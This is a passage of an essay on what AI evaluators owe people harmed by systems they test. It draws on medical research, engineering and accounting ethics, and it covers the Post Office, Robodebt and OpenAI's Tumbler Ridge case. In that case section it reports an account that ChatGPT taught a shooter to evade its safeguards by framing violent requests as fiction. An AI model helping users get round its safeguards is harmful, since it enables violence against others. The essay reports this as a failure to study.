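The better argument for the broad view may be that nobody else is looking for these harms. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) repeats a warning from Costanza-Chock and colleagues that system-level and societal harms are less likely to surface without independent scrutiny. But if evaluators must act on the harms they know about, they also have a reason to avoid finding them. A firm that fears a dispute with the hospital could leave appointments out of its log.

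### What medical researchers owe the people they study

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. A scientist who scans a volunteer's brain for a study of memory may notice what looks like a tumour. This is called an incidental finding because it lies outside the aims of the study. *When the Trial Ends* describes two extreme views of what researchers then owe the volunteer. On the first, they must treat every participant as a doctor treats a patient, which would make experiments impossible because they would keep departing from the protocol to suit each person. On the second, they owe only what the protocol demands, so they could withhold a diagnosis they were competent to make, which few people would accept.

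In 2004, Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky proposed a middle position on "ancillary care", the care that participants need but that the study does not require. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* sets out their two grounds for it. Everyone has a duty of rescue, an obligation to make a reasonable effort to help a person in danger. Researchers owe participants something more because of a relationship that Richardson and Belsky call partial entrustment. Participants make themselves vulnerable by letting researchers examine their bodies and read their private information. Researchers who accept that permission take on some responsibility for what it allows them to discover.

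Two tests follow, which *Engaging with research ethics in central Francophone Africa* calls scope and strength. A need is within scope if it concerns something that the participant placed in the researcher's care by joining the study. A malaria researcher would presumably not be responsible for a participant's teeth. The strength of the duty then depends on five things:

- how badly the participant would fare without help
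- how far the participant depends on the researcher to get it
- how deep their relationship is
- how much gratitude the researcher owes
- what the help would cost

According to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*, official guidance did not clearly recognise ancillary care as an obligation until 2021, when CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, issued guidance that did.

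The scope test works quite well for AI evaluators. The gap in appointments would pass it, because the team found the gap through the access it had been given, while a rumour that the hospital overcharges uninsured patients would fail. The distinction will matter more as evaluators start working inside labs, where Charnock and colleagues expect staff to let slip concerns they have not raised with their managers.

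Entrustment transfers less well, because people affected by an AI system have usually entrusted the evaluator with nothing. The uninsured patients have never met the test team and probably don't know that it exists. *Taking it to the bank* extends the model to researchers who work with stored data, on the ground that the people in the data gave permission indirectly, but says the strength of that duty is harder to determine. This extension would cover an evaluator whose records came from patients who had agreed to research, but a tester who types invented cases into a model would have only the general duty of rescue. The theory has difficulty with an evaluator who uses patients' records without asking them. Nobody entrusted that evaluator with anything, yet it would be odd if taking the records without permission meant owing the patients less.

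The hospital team's finding also differs in that it is a percentage. A researcher who sees a tumour can tell the person who has it, but the team cannot say which uninsured patients would have got an appointment if they had been insured. Treating any one patient would not fix the problem, and the remedies that might fix it would use other people's budgets and working time.

Brain researchers share the evaluators' uncertainty, though. *A Just Standard*, on incidental findings in brain scans, concludes that the case for a duty of rescue is strong when the diagnosis and the possible treatment are clear, but that often they aren't. The hospital's team is similarly unsure of the problem and the remedy until it knows whether the nurses or the shortage of slots is to blame.

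The analogy becomes much closer when the test itself affects people. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) points out that testing can itself cause harm, and gives the example of Tesla's trials of self-driving cars on public roads. If an evaluator runs a pilot that helps decide who sees a doctor today, the patients resemble participants in a trial, even if nobody asked them to take part.

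### What engineers and computing professionals owe the public

Engineers' duty is based on public safety, so it applies even when they have no relationship with the people at risk. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

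One of the society's ethics opinions, Case 89-7, closely resembles the evaluator's problem. An owner hired an engineer, under a confidentiality agreement, to check the structure of an occupied apartment building. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned electrical and mechanical faults that broke the applicable codes and that the engineer realised could injure the occupants. The engineer, who was not a specialist in either field, warned the owner and briefly noted the conversation in the report, but told nobody else. The society's Board of Ethical Review concluded that the engineer acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities.

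That engineer could have made all the main arguments for the narrow view, because the faults were outside the contract and the engineer's competence, and were covered by a promise of confidentiality. The board still put the occupants first. However, the building violated a written standard that an authority had the power to enforce. No written standard sets an acceptable gap in same-day appointments, and the hospital's evaluator may not find any inspector whose job covers it. States also license engineers and can revoke their licences, whereas anyone may call themselves an AI evaluator.

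The ACM Code of Ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery last revised in 2018, says computing professionals should thoroughly evaluate computer systems and their impacts, and report signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, the code says it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. It also warns that careless reporting can do harm, and it tells members to accept only work they are competent to do. Members may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of law or of the code, but only to appropriate authorities.

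This duty is already graded, but it leaves much unresolved. Whether the nurses' choices count as a risk of the computer system depends on how broadly one defines the system. The ACM can discipline only its own members, and many evaluators are not members. Accountants have a more detailed standard for suspected law-breaking by a client, which prescribes steps inside and outside the organisation.

### Applying a graded duty

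Medicine and engineering don't support the view that professionals may ignore a serious danger because it was not in the contract, but they also don't require professionals to fix everything they notice. The graded view fits both fields best, and the hypothetical hospital example shows how it might work.

| What strengthens the duty | How it applies to the hospital's test team |
|---|---|
| Severity: people will suffer badly if nobody acts | High for a patient with chest pain, low for one with a mild rash |
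| Certainty: the evidence is good | Good for the gap itself once enough patients are in the log, poor for its cause |
| Power to help: the evaluator can do something useful | The team can tell managers at little cost but cannot open slots |
| Nobody else will act | Likely, if the hospital does not routinely collect these figures |

On these facts, the team has a strong duty to tell the managers and little reason, so far, to go to the press. It would have a stronger reason to do so if patients with chest pain were going home untreated and the managers had read the report and done nothing. The team may also have a legal duty to report, regardless of the ethical considerations.

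When the strength of the duty to act depends on several factors, evaluators who would rather not act can easily find one that excuses them, for example by calling the evidence uncertain or assuming that a regulator already knows. Honest evaluators could also weigh the same facts differently. Some obligations should therefore apply regardless of these factors. An evaluator should always tell the client about a serious harm that the test revealed, and should never overstate in a report what the test covered. For other obligations, evaluators and clients can agree in the contract how to respond to each kind of finding, before either side knows whose reputation the results could damage.

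### Deciding what to examine

Evaluators can escape a duty to act on harms by not looking for them, so the duty must also cover what they agree to examine. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this choice with an old joke among statisticians that it is very hard to make a biased coin, but people can throw a fair one in a biased way. An auditor could test the coin or watch the person who throws it. The auditor could also ask whether a coin toss is a fair way to decide the matter, which no statistical test can answer.

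In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors of the most advanced developers examine the whole company. They want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
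- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer describes the product.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination.
- The public product is secure, but thieves could steal the underlying model.

Under the proposal, auditors would study the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They could widen their inquiry as issues emerged, because a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form only. If the company refused access without a good reason, they should infer that what it withheld is unfavorable. An audit at the lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance takes weeks or a few months and concentrates on one system. At the third level, which is not yet feasible, auditors would stay for years and could examine any area of concern.

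None of this would reveal the 61%. The proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, not those that only deploy it, such as the hospital. It also does not target structural risks, such as the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits of developers need to be combined with assessments of particular sectors and deployments. They defend their focus on developers by arguing that a developer's improvements reach every product built on its model. Their auditors would also judge a company against its own policies, the law and industry practice, so a system with an unjust purpose could still pass.

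Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to examine a system's purpose. For systems that materially affect areas like health care, jobs, welfare or policing, auditors would establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the consequences of its errors, and who can contest a decision. On how the problem was defined, they would record which alternatives the institution considered, what would happen without automation, and why the measure it chose represents its real goal.

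They argue that such a record would have exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for illness in the US health-risk algorithm. That seems right only if somebody has to defend the choice. The industry knew that these algorithms predicted cost, and it ranked them by how well they did so. Naming the measure would therefore have changed little.

The obvious objection to a duty to act beyond reporting is that auditors are not elected. Legislators, managers and the people affected should decide whether a county investigates more families or a hospital reserves appointments for the uninsured. Running a technical test gives auditors no special standing to decide these questions. If auditors begin to rule on policy, they may also lose the trust of people who disagree with their politics but would have accepted their measurements.

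Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not decide policy. But they argue that an AI system's objective is already a policy choice, and that an auditor who treats it as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. They would have the auditor identify the choice and the people responsible for it, and leave the decision to others.

That answer meets much of the objection, but even a description involves judgement. The hospital's team compared patients by insurance and could equally have compared them by age or by distance from the clinic. The objection is also stronger in some cases than in others. In Kentucky, an elected legislature decided that judges should see a recommendation against money bail, and an auditor should be slow to say that it chose badly. But a private company chose cost as the label for the health-risk algorithm, so an auditor who questions that choice is not overriding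 a democratic decision.

Wider audits also cost more and intrude on more people. Explaining the 61% would require interviewing nurses and reading more patient records. Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing among tests by taking the value of the information each would provide and subtracting its expense and expected ethical harm. Nobody can quantify these exactly, but by estimating them an evaluator could avoid collecting thousands of records to answer a question that an afternoon at the triage desk would settle.

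### How the duties divide

An employee who runs the tests and the organisation that signs the contract are in very different positions, but people often discuss the duties of "the evaluator" without distinguishing between them.

Individual testers have the least power and often take the greatest personal risk if they act. They should record what they found, tell their own organisation and refuse to sign a report they know to be misleading. Charnock and colleagues argue that individuals should also be able to go to the authorities with reasonably held concerns about serious risks, without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. Such protection makes it fairer to expect more of testers, who could otherwise lose their jobs for speaking out.

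An evaluation body can carry out much of its duty before the test begins, when it still has bargaining power. It can insist on a clause that lets it report serious harms outside the agreed scope, keep control of the wording of its report, and turn down work whose limits would mislead the public. Later, it can object if a client misrepresents the result in advertising. It should also take responsibility for raising findings, rather than leave this to the junior employee who noticed the problem.

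A lab owes more than its evaluators do, because it controls the model and usually writes the contract. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a named senior employee accountable for its response to findings, and publish its reasons for declining any recommendation. After outside tests of its models went wrong, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope with testers and set clearer processes for notification and escalation. When the harm arises at a customer's site, such as a hospital, the lab can at least warn the hospital, and it may be the only organisation that knows which other hospitals use the same product.

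The hospital, as the deployer, has the strongest duty to act. The argument from entrustment applies to it in full, because the patients did put themselves in its care. It also holds the records, employs the nurses and decides who gets the slots, so it cannot claim, as an outside tester might, that it lacks the competence or mandate to act.

Even if the hospital has a strong duty to act, the others still have duties of their own, and they may have to do more if the hospital fails to act. When several organisations know about a harm, each can easily assume that another is dealing with it. The contract should therefore name the person at the hospital who must respond to a serious finding and set a deadline.

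## How to raise the finding inside an organisation and when to go outside it

Accountancy has the most detailed written procedure for professionals who discover that a client may be doing harm. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many national accounting bodies use. Since July 2017, the code has included a standard called NOCLAR, short for non-compliance with laws and regulations. It covers any illegal act or omission, deliberate or not, by a client, its managers or anyone working under their direction.

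IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) traces the standard to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat in the early 2000s. Regulators feared that the duty of confidentiality was keeping accountants from telling the authorities what they knew, and that auditors who discovered wrongdoing simply resigned. Many AI evaluators are in a similar position, since they work under confidentiality terms and their easiest form of protest is to turn down the next job.

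### The six steps

An auditor who comes across a suspected breach works through these steps:

1. The auditor finds out what happened and in what circumstances. Suspicion is enough to start, because only a court or similar body can finally decide whether someone broke the law. The auditor may consult a lawyer or a professional body in confidence.
2. The auditor raises the matter with management, usually at least one level above the people involved. If management itself seems to be involved, the auditor goes to "those charged with governance", which usually means the board.
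3. The auditor advises them to repair the harm, to prevent any breach that has not happened yet, and to tell an authority where the law requires it or the public interest calls for it.
4. The auditor judges their response. It should be prompt, rest on an adequate investigation, and make a repeat less likely. If the client has told an authority, the auditor also considers whether it told the authority enough.
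5. The auditor decides whether to do more, which may mean telling an authority or withdrawing from the work.
6. The auditor documents how the client responded, which options the auditor considered, and the reasons for each decision.

The fifth step depends on how urgent and widespread the problem is, whether it is likely to recur, whether the auditor still trusts the managers, and whether there is credible evidence of substantial harm, financial or otherwise, to investors, employees or the public. The auditor must also ask whether a reasonable, informed outsider would probably think the decision appropriate.

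In exceptional cases, an auditor can go to an authority at once if they have reason to expect an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm and have first considered whether to speak to management. Some laws, such as those against money laundering, may forbid the auditor from warning the client.

Otherwise managers hear first, mainly because they are the people who can put things right. They may also have an innocent explanation. The standard doesn't require accountants to search for breaches, and it lets them ignore matters that are clearly trivial.

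### Why the code permits disclosure without requiring it

Where no law requires a report, the code leaves the accountant to decide whether to tell an authority. IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016) reports that some commenters on the draft wanted a duty to disclose whenever management had failed to act and disclosure was lawful, safe and in the public interest. One argument was that only such a duty would make full use of accountants' ability to detect corruption. Others wanted to leave the question to legislators, because only they can give accountants legal certainty.

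The board chose to permit disclosure mainly because its code has to work in every country. In some places no authority can investigate, or the law does not protect the accountant from being sued or dismissed. Under the code, accountants should therefore consider whether an authority can investigate, whether the law protects them, and whether disclosure would threaten anyone's physical safety. They may not disclose if doing so would be illegal. Disclosure to an appropriate authority in good faith does not count as a breach of confidentiality under the code.

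Critics of the draft also warned that clients would stop confiding in accountants who could report them. The board replied that most managers have nothing to hide, and that those concealing their own part in a breach would not be candid under any rule. This answer is less convincing for AI evaluation, because the law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, while even an honest lab can usually turn away an evaluator who has a right to report. An ethics code would also not release evaluators from a confidentiality agreement they had signed, so they need permission to report written into the contract.

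### Why withdrawing is not enough

An auditor who resigns is no longer associated with the breach, but the breach continues and the client has lost the person most likely to object. The code therefore treats withdrawal as one possible further action and "not a substitute" for the others, although in some countries it may be the only step the law allows.

The code also makes it harder for a client to hide a suspected breach by changing auditors. If an auditor has withdrawn over the suspected breach and the proposed successor asks for the relevant facts, the old auditor must provide all of them, even if the client objects, unless the law forbids it.

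AI evaluators have no comparable rule. If the test firm in the hospital example resigned over the gap in appointments, the hospital could hire another firm to measure only accuracy, and the new firm would have no reason to log appointments. Evaluators could ask for a contract term that lets them brief their successors. Refusing to sign a misleading report is still right, but the evaluator should first put the finding in writing to someone who can act on it.

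### Why auditors have heavier duties than other accountants

NOCLAR applies to all professional accountants but demands more of some than of others. The right-hand column suggests the nearest equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Accountant | What the standard demands | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of financial statements | All six steps, including a written record | A body that audits a developer or deployer and gives an opinion on it |
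| Outside accountant doing other work, such as tax advice | Try to understand the matter, raise it with management and consider further action; a written record is optional | A firm hired for one narrow test |
| Senior accountant employed by the organisation | Broadly the same as an auditor | The head of safety at a lab or a hospital |
| Other employed accountant | Tell a superior or use the organisation's reporting procedure | The tester who first noticed the gap |

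Auditors have more access to records, managers and the board than most other outside accountants, whose jobs may be brief and narrow. The public also expects more of auditors. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) gave senior in-house accountants nearly the same duties as auditors because they have influence inside the organisation. It refused to exempt other outside accountants and less senior in-house accountants entirely, reasoning that their duties were already light.

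This division would suit AI evaluation well. A junior tester could fulfil their duty by telling a superior, who would then have to do considerably more. But access and responsibility don't always go together in AI. Evaluators who work inside a lab may see as much as an auditor does, even if their contract describes them as providing one narrow service. Their duties should depend on what they can see and whom they can reach, whatever the contract calls them.

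### How well the procedure works, and where it stops

Nobody has shown that the NOCLAR standard changes what accountants do. IESBA (2026) is reviewing the standard and expects to finish in March 2027. In response to IESBA's survey for the review, the International Federation of Accountants, the profession's global body, wrote that there was little empirical evidence that the standard had influenced behaviour or improved outcomes. The federation called the rules long and complex, asked for simpler ones, and added that accountants may still fear retaliation even where the law protects them. Organisations resolve many cases privately, so the lack of data does not show that the standard has failed. Evaluators can use its steps as a sensible order of work, but not as a proven remedy.

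The larger limit for AI is that the standard covers breaches of law, and much of the harm institutions do is lawful. A training example in IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* shows this, though it was not written to. A company's facial recognition product is selling badly because customers have learned that it is biased, and a manager launders money to hide the falling income. The accountant has a duty to respond because of the laundering, and the bias appears only as the reason sales fell. Similarly, a hospital that favours insured patients for ordinary appointments may not be breaking any law.

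The standard also does not cover breaches by third parties, such as a company that a client has asked the accountant to examine. If the developer of the triage assistant had hired the test firm, the hospital would be a third party, so the standard would not apply even if the hospital had broken the law. The code suggests that accountants may still find the steps useful in such cases.

Evaluators therefore need a standard other than the law to judge conduct by. They could use the hospital's own policy on equal treatment, a professional code that binds its nurses, or a promise it made to patients or funders. If the hospital has promised to see patients in order of medical need and is not doing so, evaluators can report the broken promise without relying on their own view of fairness. Where no such standard exists, they can still report the harm, but they should expect managers to ask why it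 is an evaluator's concern, and they should have more evidence of serious harm before going outside the organisation.

### Raising the hospital's finding

Suppose the hospital's own test team has logged eight weeks of recommendations. The assistant recommended a same-day appointment for 1,000 uninsured patients, and 610 got one. Of the other 390, 12 had reported chest pain. The team doesn't know whether anyone helped them.

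The tester who finds those twelve patients should phone the doctor on duty immediately, because a memo would take too long, then give the patients' names and note the time of the call. This is similar to the accountants' exception for imminent harm. The tester doesn't need to have a view on what caused the gap before calling.

The memo about the gap itself should go to someone above the people whose decisions may have caused it. The nursing manager supervises the triage nurses and sets the rules for appointment slots, so the team writes to the chief medical officer and copies in the head of patient safety. If the chief medical officer had personally ordered staff to keep slots for insured patients, the team would go to the board. The memo might read:

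> From 1 March to 25 April, the triage assistant recommended same-day appointments for 1,000 uninsured patients and 3,000 insured patients. Of these, 610 uninsured patients (61%) and 2,640 insured patients (88%) got one. At the insured patients' rate, about 270 more uninsured patients would have got one. We have checked the data for missing and duplicate records. We do not know the cause. The clinic that accepts uninsured patients may run out of slots, nurses may judge these patients differently, or both. We also do not know whether the gap existed before the assistant was introduced. Twelve uninsured patients who did not get an appointment had reported chest pain, and we gave their names to the duty doctor by phone this morning. Please keep all triage logs and arrival times, and tell us by 15 May who is investigating, what they have found, and what the hospital will do in the meantime.

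The memo lists the explanations that have not been ruled out, so that nobody can later dismiss the finding by pointing to one of them. It also asks for specific things by a specific date, so that a failure to respond is easy to recognise.

If an outside firm ran the test, a senior person there should send the memo so that a junior tester does not have to confront the client. A firm working for the developer would ask the developer in writing to inform the hospital by a set date, unless the contract allowed the firm to contact the hospital directly. Either way, the developer should receive the overall figures without patients' names, because it can warn other hospitals that use the assistant.

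A good response need not agree with the team. The chief medical officer might show that most of the 390 patients went straight to the emergency department and saw a doctor there within the hour. The team would then check a sample of the records and, if they confirmed this, correct the finding and close the matter. The team should be less willing to accept a plan to study the issue with no set date, or a request that the developer adjust the assistant's scores.

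The table gives one possible timetable. The team and the managers should agree on something like it before the test begins.

| Deadline | A sufficient response | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | A clinician contacts the twelve patients | If nobody does, the team calls the most senior doctor available, and then an outside health authority |
| Two weeks | A named person is investigating, and staff are keeping the logs | If managers do not reply, or tell the team to stop logging, the team writes to the board |
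| Two months | The hospital has identified a likely cause and is trying a remedy | If the gap is unchanged and there is no plan, the team asks the board for a written decision |
| Four months | New figures show that the gap is closing, or the board has given good reasons for another course | If neither has happened, the team considers going outside |

The team should keep a dated record of each message, reply and decision, including decisions to wait. The record protects the people who raised the concern and lets a new manager or an outside investigator see what the hospital knew and when.

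### When to go outside

In the last row of the table, the team only "considers" going outside, since a missed deadline alone doesn't justify it. If we adapt the accountants' factors, an evaluator has a good case for going outside when the harm is serious, the evidence is credible, the organisation has had a fair chance to respond but hasn't done so adequately, and the recipient can do something about the harm. The evaluator need not give the organisation more time if serious harm is imminent or the people in charge are hiding the problem.

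Each of these conditions prevents a different mistake. If an evaluator reports outside the organisation over a small harm, or on weak evidence, the organisation may be harmed without good reason and will probably be slower to allow the next test. Reporting outside before the managers have replied may turn people who would have helped into opponents. Reporting to a body with no power over the matter puts the evaluator at risk without helping any patient.

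The hospital's team might approach the health department that licenses the hospital, the body that accredits it, or a public funder whose grant requires equal access. An accreditor or a funder may be more useful than a regulator when the harm is lawful, because it can enforce conditions that go beyond the law. The team should first get legal advice, since the law may require a report much sooner than this timetable would, and may protect only some reports. The team should decide separately whether to publish the finding.

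Managers can use any fixed timetable to delay, by answering every letter on the last permitted day and promising a little more each time. The team should therefore judge what has changed for patients and give little weight to the number of replies. Four months is often too short to change how a hospital staffs its clinics, so the hospital does not have to close the gap by then, but it does have to show that the gap is closing or explain why it chose another course.

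### Second Sight and the Post Office

Three well-known failures show how such a procedure can break down. The first two involved automation without AI. In one, the UK Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system to track the money in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

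In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate subpostmasters' complaints. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm wrote that it had so far found no system-wide problem with the Horizon software. It also described two defects that had affected 76 branches, and criticised Post Office investigators for trying to recover money without looking for the cause of a shortfall. The Post Office publicly presented the report as support for Horizon.

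The report did prompt one important step inside the Post Office. A week later, the barrister Simon Clarke advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had known about the defects and had not told the courts. The Post Office had some old cases reviewed, but convicted subpostmasters and their lawyers did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual cases for a mediation scheme and asked the Post Office for its complete prosecution files. The Post Office refused. In February 2015, Ian Henderson, one of the firm's directors, told a parliamentary committee about the refusal. The next month, the Post Office ended the firm's engagement. In its final report, in April 2015, Second Sight questioned whether the Post Office had enough evidence for some of its theft charges. Hundreds of subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High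 Court ruled that defects in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and had done so.

Second Sight did much of what the accountants' standard recommends. It raised its concerns with its client, the Post Office, pressed for the evidence it needed and spoke openly to Parliament. But the Post Office also kept the files, brought the prosecutions, was the supposed victim of the thefts and could dismiss the firm. The committee that heard Henderson could not overturn convictions, and hundreds stood until Parliament quashed them by statute in 2024.

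An AI evaluator can guard against some of this in the contract. The client could agree to get the consent of a named third party, such as a regulator, before ending the work while a serious finding is still open. It could also agree that the evaluator may give that third party the finding and the supporting evidence if the client withholds records. A client that refuses these terms might have something to hide, which the evaluator can consider before taking the work.

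The interim report also shows how a careful sentence can mislead. "No system-wide problem so far" was accurate, but it was also the easiest line for the Post Office to repeat. In a summary, evaluators should put serious concerns before any reassurance. When they do offer reassurance, they should say in the same sentence what they have not yet been able to examine.

### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

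People inside the Australian government identified the fault in the Robodebt scheme before the harm began. Under the scheme, which began in 2015, officials took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they correctly reported no income. The government then demanded money back unless the person could disprove the debt.

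A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the responsible minister in early 2015 mentioned that the law might need to change. The proposal that reached the Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, and the commission concluded that this had misled the Cabinet.

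On a narrow view, the lawyers did their whole duty by answering the question put to them. But the procedure did not require anyone to show the Cabinet their advice or to explain in writing why the department was going ahead despite it. The accountants' fourth and sixth steps would have called for someone to judge the department's response and record it.

A second opportunity came in January 2017, when public complaints led the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees government agencies, to investigate. The Department of Social Services obtained new internal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's history and legal basis. In a report that April, the Ombudsman criticised how the government communicated with people and treated them, but did not conclude that the scheme was unlawful. Ministers and officials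 then cited the report to defend the scheme.

In 2018, an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped averaging in November 2019. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

A report to an authority does not necessarily end an evaluator's responsibility, because the authority can judge only what it sees. If the hospital told its regulator that the assistant was 92% accurate but left out the 61% figure, the test team would know the report was incomplete. The team should ask the managers to correct it and, if they refuse, treat the refusal as a strong reason to contact the regulator directly. Evaluators should also issue a signed and dated final version of any serious finding, because an organisation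 can more easily disown a draft.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

In the third case, the staff who saw a warning could have taken it directly to the police. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the flag came from tools that monitor customers for misuse. This was not an evaluation, but the staff who read the conversations faced the same decision as evaluators about whether to go outside the company.

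About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police about Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed her account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, and then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before killing herself.

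O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Human reviewers had considered referring the account to the police but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

People disagree about who decided not to tell the police. In 30 complaints, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that department was involved or that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued, and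 no court has yet tested the allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

O'Leary's letter described several changes, some of which had begun months earlier:

- Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases.
- Reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method and a time.
- OpenAI would set up a direct contact with Canadian police.
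- It would improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds of its automated systems.

Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police. In April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still describes the test for contacting the police as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, so the wording of the threshold has changed less than the way reviewers apply it. It is harder to estimate how many harmless people OpenAI would report to the police under the new rules than to say afterwards that the rules would have caught a known attacker.

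That question is the core of the privacy case for a high threshold. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the choice as one between public safety and protection from surveillance by companies and governments. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI had earlier given users' privacy as its reason for not automatically referring some cases to the police. People use chatbots to write violent fiction, describe frightening thoughts and ask about crimes in the news. If they expect the company to report them, some who need help may stop talking about their problems. A police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

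Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, which is about 100,000 people. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the false alarms and recognise 81 of the 90 planners. The police would receive about 1,081 names, with roughly 12 innocent people for every planner. If the reviewers lowered their threshold and recognised 86 planners but cleared only 95% of the false alarms, the police would receive the names of five more planners and 4,000 more innocent people.

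Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a name and on how many lives the five would have taken. A company has no special authority to settle this alone, and it has a business interest in the answer, because both a missed attack and a reputation for reporting customers can hurt it. This is a good reason for governments to set the threshold, or at least review it.

The accountants' standard suggests another problem with OpenAI's original test. Under that standard, an accountant may skip the internal steps and go straight to an authority only if the harm is imminent. When there is time to follow those steps, credible evidence of substantial harm can be enough to justify going to an authority. OpenAI required imminence for any police referral, so a serious threat without a date could not qualify. The comparison is limited because accountants report organisations,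 and a private person has a stronger claim to privacy. Still, reviewers who think a threat is credible but not imminent should have some option between closing an account and calling the police. They could ask an outside threat specialist to assess the conversations without the user's name, or set a date to look at the case again.

Outsiders still can't judge how well OpenAI applied its test, because the company has kept the conversations from them. Weichel reports that it refused British Columbia's request for the chat history. It has also gone to court to challenge an order by the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In September, Mother Jones published an account in which ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent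 requests as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If the account is accurate, the model was at fault as well as the process around it.

Evaluators rarely encounter identifiable attackers, but those who work inside labs or read real conversations may. Their agreement with the lab should state who decides whether to refer a case, how quickly, and what a reviewer can do if overruled. The person who decides should not also be responsible for the company's reputation. To check its threshold for referral, the lab could regularly give outside clinicians and police advisers a sample of anonymised cases it chose not to refer, and count how often they would have referred the case.

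## How to decide whether to deploy, restrict or withdraw the system

While the hospital's managers look for the cause of the gap, the assistant keeps giving advice. Someone usually has to decide before the investigation is finished whether it should continue. Besides keeping or scrapping the system, they can restrict its use.

| Option | When it fits | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Every group does at least as well as under the existing process, and any harm is small or easy to undo | Switch the assistant on in every clinic |
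| Launch with conditions | The system helps, and someone can control a known problem | Switch it on, reserve some same-day slots for uninsured patients and check the figures weekly |
| Limit to some settings | The system helps in some places and does harm in others | Use it only in clinics that have enough slots |
| Pause | There is credible evidence of serious harm, but its cause or size is unclear | Switch it off for a month while the team investigates |
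| Withdraw | The system does worse than the existing process, and no repair is likely soon | Remove it and return to the nurses' own judgement |

Conditions on deployment help only if someone checks them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after launch. A useful condition specifies a metric, who monitors it and what that person will do if it gets worse.

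A right of appeal is a popular condition of deployment, but it offers little protection here. An uninsured patient who is told to come back tomorrow cannot know that an insured patient with the same symptoms got a slot today, so they have no reason to appeal. Appeals may not reassure people either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

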